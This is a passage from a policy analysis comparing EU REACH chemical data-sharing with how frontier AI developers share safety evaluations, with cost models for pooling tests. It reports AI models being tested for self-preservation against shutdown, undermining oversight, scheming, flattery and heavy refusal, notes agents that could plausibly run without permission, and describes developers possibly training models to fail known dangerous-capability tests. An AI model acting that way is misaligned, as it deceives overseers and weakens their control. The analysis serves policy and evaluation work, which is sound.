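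That rate also does not apply to all registrations, because ECHA looks for substances of potential concern and for high-volume substances with gaps in the most important hazard data, and so expects to find problems in the dossiers it picks. Some groups fail a check because they have no study at all, while others have a study but describe it too briefly, or use data on a similar substance without explaining why the comparison is valid. Correcting a poor explanation may cost little compared with carrying out a missing study of effects on reproduction.

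Germany's environment agency reached a similar conclusion about quality, using existing empirical data, some of it from ECHA, rather than a new random sample (Umweltbundesamt, 2020). The data indicated that a relevant part of the registration dossiers did not meet the requirements of REACH. The study, which looked at how to improve the law, then examined what the completeness check and dossier evaluation could each legally do about the problem and how much each had achieved in practice.

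The chemical industry's own review also suggests weaknesses in registered dossiers. Cefic's members began a voluntary programme in 2019 to re-examine old dossiers. According to *CEFIC has issued its sixth progress report* (Warmington, 2025), companies reviewed 2,514 dossiers in 2024 and had updated, or would update, about 73% of them with new information, such as hazard data or a better description of the substance. Companies chose which dossiers to review and may have started with the ones they knew were weak, and some of the updates had not yet been made. Even so, 73% is a high share for dossiers that had already passed registration.

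The missing data are sometimes important. In more than 15% of the cases in 2025 where companies supplied the information ECHA had demanded, the agency recommended that member states consider further measures to control the substance's risks. In those cases, the group had saved money by not providing information that turned out to be relevant to safety. The studies in the other cases may still have been worth the money, since a finding of no hazard is also useful.

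Data quality appears to have improved. ECHA's *Five years on* (2026), a notice of its report on how REACH worked between 2021 and 2025, mentions better registration dossiers but also many substances that still await full evaluation. ECHA's announcement of the same report, which Certifico (2026) republished, lists the availability and quality of data and the lack of timely updates among the remaining problems. Eight years after the forums ended, companies had registered their substances and were sharing data on them, but ECHA still could not rely on the data to be complete or current.

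### Costs and benefits of sharing

Companies' direct costs for registration came to about €2.1 billion, nearly twice the €1.1 billion forecast. This total includes work that companies would have had to do even if each had registered alone, so the overrun can't be blamed entirely on data sharing.

Sharing probably contributed to it, since the European Commission's 2015 study found that dossier work and coordination for a substance between 100 and 1,000 tonnes cost more than twice the forecast.

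The same study allows a rough estimate of how much companies in that tonnage band saved by sharing data. Data for one substance cost about €34,000, and each company paid about €14,700 on average. Producing the same data alone would therefore have cost a company about €19,300 more. Each company that shared data also spent about €9,300 on joint registration and running the forum, so its net saving was about €10,000, roughly half of what it saved on data.

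This estimate depends on how complete the dossiers were. Suppose the group left out a required study costing €100,000. With that study included, each company would have paid €134,000 for the data on its own, or about €58,000 if the same number of companies split the cost. Sharing would then have saved each company about €76,000 on data, with little extra coordination. Incomplete dossiers therefore make sharing look less valuable than it would be if companies did all the required tests.

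The number of duplicate studies avoided is harder to estimate, because nobody can observe how many tests companies would have commissioned on their own. At the 2018 deadline, registrations outnumbered substances by 21,807. If every registrant had needed its own data set, companies would have produced that many extra sets. That is an upper limit, because some companies would have given up the substance instead, and others already had their own studies.

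Many of those sets would also have contained few animal tests or none. For existing substances at 1 to 10 tonnes a year, REACH requires the full set of basic data only if the substance shows signs of particular risk. Otherwise a company need only supply physical and chemical properties, such as the melting point. Sharing data spares far more animals at higher volumes, where REACH requires long studies on rodents and several companies often register the same substance.

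Sharing animal tests spares animals even if legal and administrative costs make it no cheaper than testing separately. When eleven companies rely on one 90-day study, they avoid testing on ten more groups of rats. Lawmakers accepted some of the administrative cost for this reason, and a purely financial comparison omits this benefit.

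## What AI developers share today, and who pays

None of the main AI laws in the EU or the United States requires frontier developers to share dangerous-capability evaluations or their cost with each other. As of December 2026, developers voluntarily share some safety information through an industry body, government institutes and non-profit evaluators. Taxpayers and donors pay for much of the testing.

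### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members fund it. Competitors join the forum voluntarily, as they do a REACH consortium, but it does not file anything with a regulator for them, and each member still tests its own models.

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and ways to corrupt the data a model learns from. All the members signed, but sharing is voluntary, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. A member can therefore use what the others send without sending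 anything back.

Members have used the agreement to share collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The *Progress Update* also says that legal safeguards protect members' intellectual property and keep the exchanges within competition law. The exchanges are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much each company contributed. Members may also brief a government agency on a new capability or early test results. The Forum treats these briefings as separate from formal incident reporting.

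The forum also publishes technical reports that anyone can read. Two from 2025 deal with biological risk, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025). In March it proposed three tiers for information from biosafety evaluations: public, limited to trusted experts, and private to the company. In May it described a threshold of biological capability above which a model may need further assessment or stronger safeguards.

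These reports save other developers some work. A company that has never tested a model for biological risk can learn what its larger competitors look for and at what point they become concerned. It would still need the test questions, the specialists and the human volunteers. The three tiers also mean that members expect to withhold some results from the public and even from trusted experts.

Members have also pooled some money. In October 2023 the forum and several philanthropic donors announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for independent research, including new ways to evaluate models. This is the closest the industry has come to sharing the cost of evaluations, but the companies funded grants to outside researchers rather than splitting the cost of tests that each of them needed.

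### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's public models, and in August they published the results. Each company relaxed some of its models' safeguards for the tests. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

OpenAI tested whether the Claude models followed the right instructions when instructions conflicted, whether they resisted jailbreaks, how often they made things up, and whether they schemed in situations that rewarded deception. The Claude models did well on conflicting instructions but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke false answers, they refused up to 70% of the time, which reduced their errors but made them less useful. OpenAI's reasoning models refused much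 less often but made more mistakes.

Anthropic put OpenAI's models into simulated situations to see whether they would flatter users, help with misuse, protect themselves from shutdown or undermine oversight. It found that o3 behaved at least as well overall as its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests, including some about biological weapons. Most models from both companies sometimes flattered users to a worrying degree.

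The companies mostly tested alignment, meaning how a model tends to behave, rather than dangerous capabilities. A model that complies with a request for help with a biological attack may still lack the knowledge to be useful, and the exercise did not measure how much it could actually help. Neither company gave the other a private test to run. Each tester kept control of its methods, used its own staff and published its findings, so there were no joint costs to divide.

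Still, the exercise gave each company a check it could not easily have produced itself. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, Anthropic argued that designing such scenarios involves too many choices for any single team to explore. A tester may get good results more easily from its own model because it knows that model better, so small differences between the companies' scores mean little.

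Commercial rivalry restricted access at about the same time. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude in August 2025, alleging that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service. Anthropic said it would keep access open for safety evaluations, but this was voluntary. Under REACH, by contrast, ECHA can override a data owner that refuses access to an animal study.

### Government testing

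The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test frontier models before and after release, and developers take part voluntarily. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how initial consultations grew into continuing tests, in which both institutes have access to models at several stages of development. Governments contribute what companies cannot easily buy, particularly knowledge of national security threats, some of it classified.

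In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release. They examined what the models could do in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and published reports on both models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that both institutes also tested early and final versions of o3, as did the private evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs.

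Taxpayers pay for the institutes' staff and tests. The developer receives the findings, and the public usually sees a shorter version. Other developers learn no more than the public does, but they benefit indirectly when an institute uses the same test on several companies' models, because the institute designs the test only once and its staff run it the same way each time.

The UK institute also offers all developers free use of Inspect, a software framework for writing and running evaluations. Inspect is a public good in the economist's sense, and a government paid for it. Developers that use it do not have to build their own framework, but they still have to write the dangerous parts of a test or get them from someone else.

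Government institutes also share work with each other, including through an international network set up in 2024 that has run joint testing exercises. In the third, in July 2025, members tested AI agents, models that can use tools and take actions on their own. Singapore led the work on leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and the UK led the work on cyberattacks. The exercise was meant to improve the institutes' methods, not to rank models. The governments divided the work among themselves, as companies do in a REACH consortium, but did not need developers to agree on a price.

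### Evaluators inside the companies

Private evaluators long worked mainly from outside the companies, often in the last weeks before a release. Outside teams assessed GPT-5 for autonomy, deception, planning of laboratory work and offensive hacking. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes these assessments as a supplement to the company's own evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, little information and little time, which can make their results less reliable.

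Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of a finished model come too late for some risks. A company may use a model internally for months before selling it, and the model could cause serious harm in that time. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive or undermine their developers, therefore argued for evaluators with the same access as employees.

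Anthropic and OpenAI both promised this in September 2026. They also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Neither promise is legally binding.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started to give access to a team from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and workspace, and could use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions in predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

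METR had already started a study in August of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Over eleven weeks, its staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their estimate that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

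In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. For this review, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. So METR could publish an unwelcome finding, but readers have to trust its reading of evidence they cannot see. A company that buys a letter of access to a toxicity study it may not read is in much the same position.

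Anthropic let METR use its models for free, but METR took no payment. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that its general policy is not to take payment from AI companies for risk assessments. The policy protects METR's independence, but it means that donors pay the staff who examine some of the world's richest AI companies.

Anthropic's agreement with the consultancy Accenture is much larger. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture's specialist AI business will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges in the same announcement that independent evaluation has no settled funding system. It aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including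 their funding.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months checking whether models try to escape their developers' control. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

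Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has published its terms in the most detail. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot that starts in early December. Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour and will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff and pays for computing power, but Transluce and its staff accept no payment.

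OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from its report. Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models, although it can say publicly if the restrictions affected its conclusions. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Competitors will therefore see only results on released models, which they could have partly tested themselves.

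Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also bar it from publishing anything it learned by talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's published principles also give the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Such a delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use.

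Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but argued that it offered less than the employee-level access promised by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Many safety researchers agreed, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz also thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work, and mentioned a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

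Most of this work concerns alignment, monitoring and the pace of AI research, so it would not replace shared tests for biological or cyber capability. But it shows that developers will let outsiders see information they would not give a competitor, provided the developers can control what becomes public.

### One evaluator, four competitors

In February and March 2026, METR assessed four competitors in a single exercise. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information. METR tested the models, wrote a private report for each company, and asked which non-public details it could disclose. It then published a joint report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

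METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not yet make such an operation hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the joint report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements.

In this exercise, METR did roughly what a trustee does under REACH. It collected confidential information from competitors and published an overall result without revealing any company's secrets to the others. But a REACH trustee mostly adds up figures, while METR had to judge what the evidence meant. The companies also had some influence over how METR presented that judgement.

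METR disclosed that any company could have left the pilot without the public finding out, at any time before approving the use of its information. METR also said that it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, left out some unflattering claims that it considered weak or not very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It explained that its work depends on good relations with them. A body with a legal right to the information would not need to be so careful.

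### What the law requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to REACH's basic duty to test. It requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model fail. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These duties began in August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, and can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

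Developers can use a code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to evaluate their models with enough elicitation to show what a determined attacker could achieve. They must also appoint independent outside evaluators, unless they cannot find qualified ones or the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code requires "appropriate" access for evaluators without specifying what that means.

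The code's introductory principles recognise that companies could save effort by sharing evaluation methods or infrastructure, but they do not require anyone to share. They set no price and create no authority to settle disputes. A company that asks a competitor for a test has no remedy under the code if the competitor refuses.

A signatory may, however, rely partly on an earlier assessment of another model. If its new model scores no higher on general benchmarks than a "safe reference model" and has no known differences from it that would raise the risk, the signatory can skip some of the work, including the outside evaluation. This resembles read-across between similar chemicals under REACH.

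To use the exemption, the signatory must know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards. Under the code, a signatory that developed the reference model itself is presumed to know enough. It would rarely know as much about a competitor's unpublished model. The rule therefore mainly spares a company from repeating its own tests and does little to help one company rely on another's.

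American state laws focus on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model they release, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They may redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security.

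SB 53 requires developers to publish some results, so competitors can read them. A rival might learn from a summary that a model gave little help with a biological attack. But the summary can leave out the questions, prompts and raw scores, and without them the rival cannot use it to test its own model.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at about the same time and goes further by requiring large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require such audits. If five developers each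 commission an audit, together they will pay for similar work five times, though the auditors may reuse their methods from one client to the next.

Congress has not passed a comparable law. Three main proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the newsletter Transformer. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies. The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. All three focus on developers' duties to the government rather than to each other.

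A government regulator that tested every company's models could avoid some duplication without any sharing between competitors, because it would own the tests. Taxpayers would bear the cost unless the law also charged the companies a fee. The EU has partly adopted this approach, since the Commission can evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Developers there must still evaluate their own models first. They are required to test but not to share, as chemical companies would have been if REACH had left out its forums.

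### The 2023 proposal for a consortium

In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) proposed a more organised system before most of these arrangements existed. AI developers and outside evaluators would join one international consortium, which would decide which evaluations were most urgent, delegate them to accredited evaluators, and develop standards from the results. It would also help coordinate the response when an evaluation revealed a serious risk.

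One argument for the consortium was that developers, evaluators and regulators would otherwise all have to deal with each other separately. With five developers, six evaluators and four regulators, for example, they would need 74 separate relationships for each organisation to deal with every organisation in the other two groups, but only 15 if they all worked through one consortium.

Evaluators at the time were also few and narrowly focused. Gruetzemacher and colleagues listed six third-party organisations working on large-scale risks in September 2023, and could not name any partners for four of them. They thought the organisations working with frontier developers concentrated on extreme risks and neglected others, such as harm to the economy or to political systems. A central body could direct effort to the neglected risks.

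They were also concerned about conflicts of interest, and listed evaluators' limited independence and "perverse incentives" among the problems the consortium should address. They objected to a suggestion that developers should carry out most capability evaluations themselves, and wanted third parties to help evaluate capabilities, how people use a model, and its wider effects on society. If the consortium assigns the evaluator, a developer cannot choose a lenient one.

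However, developers would be members of the consortium, so they might influence which tests it considers urgent or whom it accredits. The risk would be greater if they also provided most of its budget. The proposal left fundraising until after consultation, further research and workshops, and had no equivalent of REACH's rule that a company must pay its share before it can sell. Without such a rule, a developer could read the consortium's published standards without paying to join.

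Evaluators have since taken up part of the idea. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions evaluators should work under, and Transluce will use it to document its terms at OpenAI. The standard makes it easier to compare companies' restrictions, but it does not give evaluators the power to demand better terms.

### Where companies can free-ride

All of today's sharing arrangements leave someone able to benefit without paying.

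| Arrangement | Who bears the cost | Who can benefit without sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum reports | Forum members | Developers outside the forum |
| The forum's 2025 agreement | The member that finds a flaw or threat | Members that contribute little |
| OpenAI–Anthropic exercise | The two companies | Developers that learn from the published results |
| Government testing | Taxpayers | Developers that receive findings or use free software |
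| METR and Transluce assessments | Mainly donors, with computing power from the company | The assessed company and its competitors |

Using what others paid for is not always harmful. When the UK government gives away software, it wants as many developers as possible to use it. The harm comes when a company that would have paid for a useful test waits instead because someone else may publish one. The EU's duty to use state-of-the-art methods only partly limits this waiting, since a company can meet the duty with a good public test that others paid for.

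Information about attacks is somewhat less vulnerable to free-riding. A company that warns its competitors about a jailbreak loses little, and it may gain if the warning prevents an incident that would damage the whole industry's reputation. A company that shares an expensive test of dangerous capabilities loses more, because it gives away the work and may help a rival release a model sooner.

Developers outside the voluntary system contribute least. METR has tested models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, the maker of Qwen, without their involvement. It could do this because anyone can download those models, but the companies did not give METR the access and free use that its partners provide. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported in April 2026 that DeepSeek said its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models. A company that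 close to the frontier needs much the same tests as its American competitors.

A developer can also choose to take part only when it expects a good result. METR's pilot let companies withdraw silently, so the public could not have known whether a company left because it was short of staff or because it disliked the findings. Under REACH, by contrast, a company that opts out of the shared data has to tell ECHA and the earlier registrants.

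### The case for leaving it voluntary

Defenders of the present system can point out that frontier developers are few and know each other well. The Frontier Model Forum had six members after Amazon and Meta joined, whereas an average of 18 companies pre-registered each substance under REACH, and some SIEFs had thousands of participants. In a group of six, the others may stop sharing with a company that never contributes. Developers also have their own reasons to test, including legal duties, liability and fear of a public disaster, so it is unlikely that none would test.

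Voluntary arrangements have also grown quickly. Within three years of founding a forum, developers were exchanging jailbreaks, testing each other's models and giving outsiders access to internal ones. Legislators would have struggled to specify these arrangements in advance, and a law written in 2023 might have required companies to share tests that are now too easy to be useful. REACH could list its required studies in annexes because toxicologists had decades of experience with those studies.

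Running different tests can also reveal mistakes in any one of them. Anthropic's work on OpenAI's models was valuable partly because it used methods that OpenAI had not designed. A compulsory scheme that settled on one shared test would lose some of this benefit unless it also paid for alternatives.

These are good reasons not to copy REACH wholesale, but they are weaker evidence that companies share enough. Companies have been most willing to share warnings, general methods and results on models that are already public. They have kept control over who can access internal models and what evidence outsiders may publish. Having few members helps only if they can see who contributes, and it is hard for outsiders to judge whether they can, because the forum's exchanges are confidential.

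The embedded programmes are too new to settle the question. METR's work at Anthropic led to a public disagreement with the company within three months, which probably would not have happened if the arrangement were purely cosmetic. OpenAI's programme offers less access than its chief executive promised in September, and nobody could compel the company to offer more. Transluce hopes for a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but the two sides have not agreed on the details.

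## What parts of a frontier evaluation can be shared, and what results reveal to rivals

Registrants of one chemical can rely on the same study because they sell the same molecule. AI developers sell different models, so they can share much of the work that goes into a test, but each model needs its own result.

Even successive models from one company can perform very differently. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes three OpenAI models' attempts to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports median times of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anyone who judged the two later models by GPT-5.6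 Sol's result would have badly underestimated them.

### When one result can cover several models

The closest AI equivalent of a shared substance is an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Cloud companies that offer the same model can confirm in minutes that their files are identical by comparing checksums, which are short codes calculated from a file. This is much easier than comparing the impurities in two chemicals.

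One test of the model's maximum capability, before safeguards are added, could serve all ten companies. They could not share a test of safeguards as easily, because each may add its own filters and tools. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers repeat safeguard tests when they train a model further, add a tool or build the model into a larger system. But an arrangement for open-weight models would do little for the leading American developers, which mostly keep their best models' weights private.

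Derived models, which a company makes by training an existing model further, are a harder case. If the further training teaches the model to answer customers politely, the original model's result is good evidence about the new one. It is weaker evidence if the training improves the model's programming, since programming skill helps with hacking.

A thorough test of the original model can cover some of these changes in advance. Testers may train the model further to find out how much an attacker could get from it. If they trained it on hacking tasks and it still could not break into a network, a company that gives it similar training is unlikely to make it much more dangerous. Testing only the unmodified model gives little evidence of what further training might add.

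Developers can also compare a new model with one already judged safe. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls this a relative capability assessment. If a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model its developer considered safe to release, the developer may conclude that the new one is safe too. If the new model performs about as well as one that needed certain safeguards, the developer may conclude that it is safe with similar safeguards. The "safe reference model" exemption in the EU's code of practice relies on much the same reasoning.

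This method relies on general ability to predict dangerous ability. It often does, but the Forum warns that two models may perform alike on general tests while one is better in a narrow area that matters for an attack. Developers also have to prompt both models the same way, keep test questions out of the training data, and check whether a low score reflects inability or refusal, since refusals can make a model look much less capable than it is.

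According to the Forum, such a comparison is usually enough for models behind the frontier. The company with the most capable model has no stronger model to compare it with, so it still has to run the expensive tests. Its competitors can then save money by comparing their models with that one, if they know enough about it.

### The parts of an evaluation

Most of an evaluation's parts do not depend on which model the developer is testing.

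| Part | What the work involves | Can developers share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Experts decide who might attack, how, and what would stop them | Yes, though details may help attackers |
| Tasks | Specialists write and check questions or exercises | Yes, if the tasks stay secret |
| Simulated network | Engineers build and defend a practice target | Yes |
| Human baseline | Volunteers attempt the tasks without the model | Yes, for a limited time |
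| Trial with people | Volunteers or experts attempt the tasks with the model | Only the design |
| Grading | People or software score the attempts | Yes |
| Elicitation | Testers bring out the model's full ability | General tools, but not work on a particular model |
| The run | The model attempts the tasks | No |

An evaluation starts with a threat model, which determines the tasks. If experts conclude that most amateurs would fail at a biological attack because they lack laboratory skills, the developer tests whether its model can guide a novice through laboratory procedures. The conclusion about amateurs is the same whether the novice uses Claude or GPT.

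A simulated network is also easy to reuse. The AI Security Institute built one such network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, Zero Energy contained no weak route for models to find, so its builders had to defend it as a careful company would. The institute expects to test other developers' models on it and can do so without rebuilding it for each one.

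Developers can also share human baselines, which reduces the number of volunteers they need. Suppose five developers each recruit 80 volunteers, 40 to attempt a biology task with the developer's model and 40 to attempt it with web search alone. Together they need 400 people. If they share one web-search group of 40, they need only 240.

They would have to recruit all the volunteers from similar backgrounds and run the trials at about the same time. Search engines now include AI answers, so people with web search alone may do better next year than this year. Sharing a baseline also means that if the 40 people in the web-search group happen to do poorly, all five models will look more dangerous than they are.

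Elicitation is only partly shareable. Developers can use the same software for running agents and agree on a minimum number of attempts, but prompts that work well on one model may work badly on another. A developer's own staff usually know its model best, but a developer that hopes for a reassuring result may not try very hard. If a rival tries harder, the rival's model will look more dangerous even when the two models are equally capable. A shared test therefore needs a shared standard of effort, or an outside team that does the elicitation for everyone.

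### How much pooling would save

Let *F* be the cost of building a test, *v* the cost of running it on one model, and *n* the number of developers, each with one model. If every developer builds its own test, they spend *n*(*F* + *v*) in total. If they build one test together and each runs it, they spend *F* + *nv*. Pooling saves (*n* − 1)*F*.

In an invented example, a test costs $5 million to build and $200,000 to run on a model, and five developers need it. They spend $26 million in total if each builds its own, but $6 million if they share one, or $1.2 million each if they split the bill equally.

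This assumes that the five would otherwise have built equivalent tests. If only 60% of each developer's building costs went on work the others also needed, the saving would be $12 million instead of $20 million. Organising the pool would also cost money: chemical companies in one tonnage band spent about 63 cents on organisation for every euro spent on data. At that rate, the pool would cost nearly $10 million in all, still well under half of $26 million.

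The figures for Zero Energy suggest that real hacking tests are also expensive to build and cheap to run. According to Constantin, the AI Security Institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network. Assuming that ten people worked on it and that each cost $200,000 a year, their time would have cost about $830,000.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 in model usage, so its 12 runs probably cost around $2,000. GPT-6 Astra's median was $429. These amounts exclude staff time for preparing and watching the runs and checking the results. Even if staff time raised the cost to $50,000 a model, five developers with separate networks would spend about $4.4 million, compared with $1.1 million if they shared one.

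Pooling saves a smaller share of the cost in trials with people, because every new model needs new volunteers, supervisors and laboratory time. Suppose the design, the tasks and the web-search group cost $1 million, and the group that uses a model costs another $2 million for each model. Five developers would spend $15 million separately and $11 million together, a saving of 27%, compared with 77% in the first example. Developers that want to do the most worthwhile pooling first should therefore start with simulated networks and automated tasks.

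### What pooling can spoil

The more people who have a test, the more likely it is to leak. If someone posts the tasks or their solutions online, developers may collect them as training data without noticing. A model can then use what it memorized to solve a task it could not otherwise have solved, and testers will overestimate its ability to attack a target it has never seen.

Leakage could explain the gap between GPT-6 Astra's scores on two versions of a hacking benchmark. OpenAI reported that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench. It scored only 39% on a version that used software vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model may have learned about the older vulnerabilities from public write-ups, but the newer ones may also have been harder, and the two scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Either way, the newer version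 was the more useful test, and testers must keep finding new vulnerabilities to keep it useful.

Developers may also tune their models to a test they know. A company eager to release a model wants a low score on a dangerous-capability test, rather than the high score it would want on an ordinary benchmark. It could train the model to fail or refuse the known tasks while leaving it able to do very similar ones. An independent body can make this harder by keeping some tasks secret and running them itself.

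Hacking tests also quickly become too easy. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute then built harder networks, and by mid-November GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the hardest, Zero Energy. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

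Other evaluators have also seen models reach the maximum score on tests of some skills but not others. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, gives average success rates on small, separate tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. It scored 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for the older model. A pool could therefore replace its network tasks and keep the evasion tasks for another round.

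A solved test still shows the minimum a model can do, but it cannot reassure anyone or distinguish a model that only just solved it from one that could do much more. A hacking test from April 2026 was out of date by the end of that year, whereas a rodent study from 1985 may still be good enough for a REACH registration today.

When tests age quickly, developers have to pay for new ones more often, which makes pooling more attractive. But a widely shared test may leak sooner, or developers may tune their models to it sooner, which weakens the case for pooling. Suppose a shared test wears out *k* times as fast as a private one. Ignoring the extra runs, the pool spends *kF* + *nv* in the time that separate developers spend *n*(*F* + *v*), so pooling is still cheaper if *k* is less than *n*. In the example with five developers, if a shared test lasted half as long as a private one, pooling would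 cost $11 million, compared with $26 million for separate testing.

Shared tests can also spread mistakes, as shared chemical dossiers do. Zero Energy had a setup error that gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended. The error probably made the network easier, and it would have affected any other company's model in the same way. A test that is too hard is more dangerous than one that is too easy, because it can miss an ability that a model has.

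Suppose five developers' models all have a dangerous ability, and any one test has a 10% chance of missing it. If the developers use five independent tests, there is a 41% chance that at least one model is missed, but almost no chance that all five are. If they share one test, there is a 10% chance that all five are missed and a 90% chance that none is. The average number of missed models is 0.5 in both cases.

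A shared test is therefore not clearly worse than separate tests. If one undetected model is enough to cause a disaster, the shared test's 10% risk is better than the 41% risk from separate tests. Separate tests are better only if developers tell each other what they find, because a company whose test found nothing would then look again after four competitors reported a dangerous capability.

The pool could also build two independent tests and run both on every model. With the same figures, this would cost $12 million, less than half the cost of working separately, and the chance that both tests miss the ability would fall to 1%. Real tests often miss the same things, so the real chance would be higher, but a second test is probably still worth the money.

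### What rivals and attackers can learn from results

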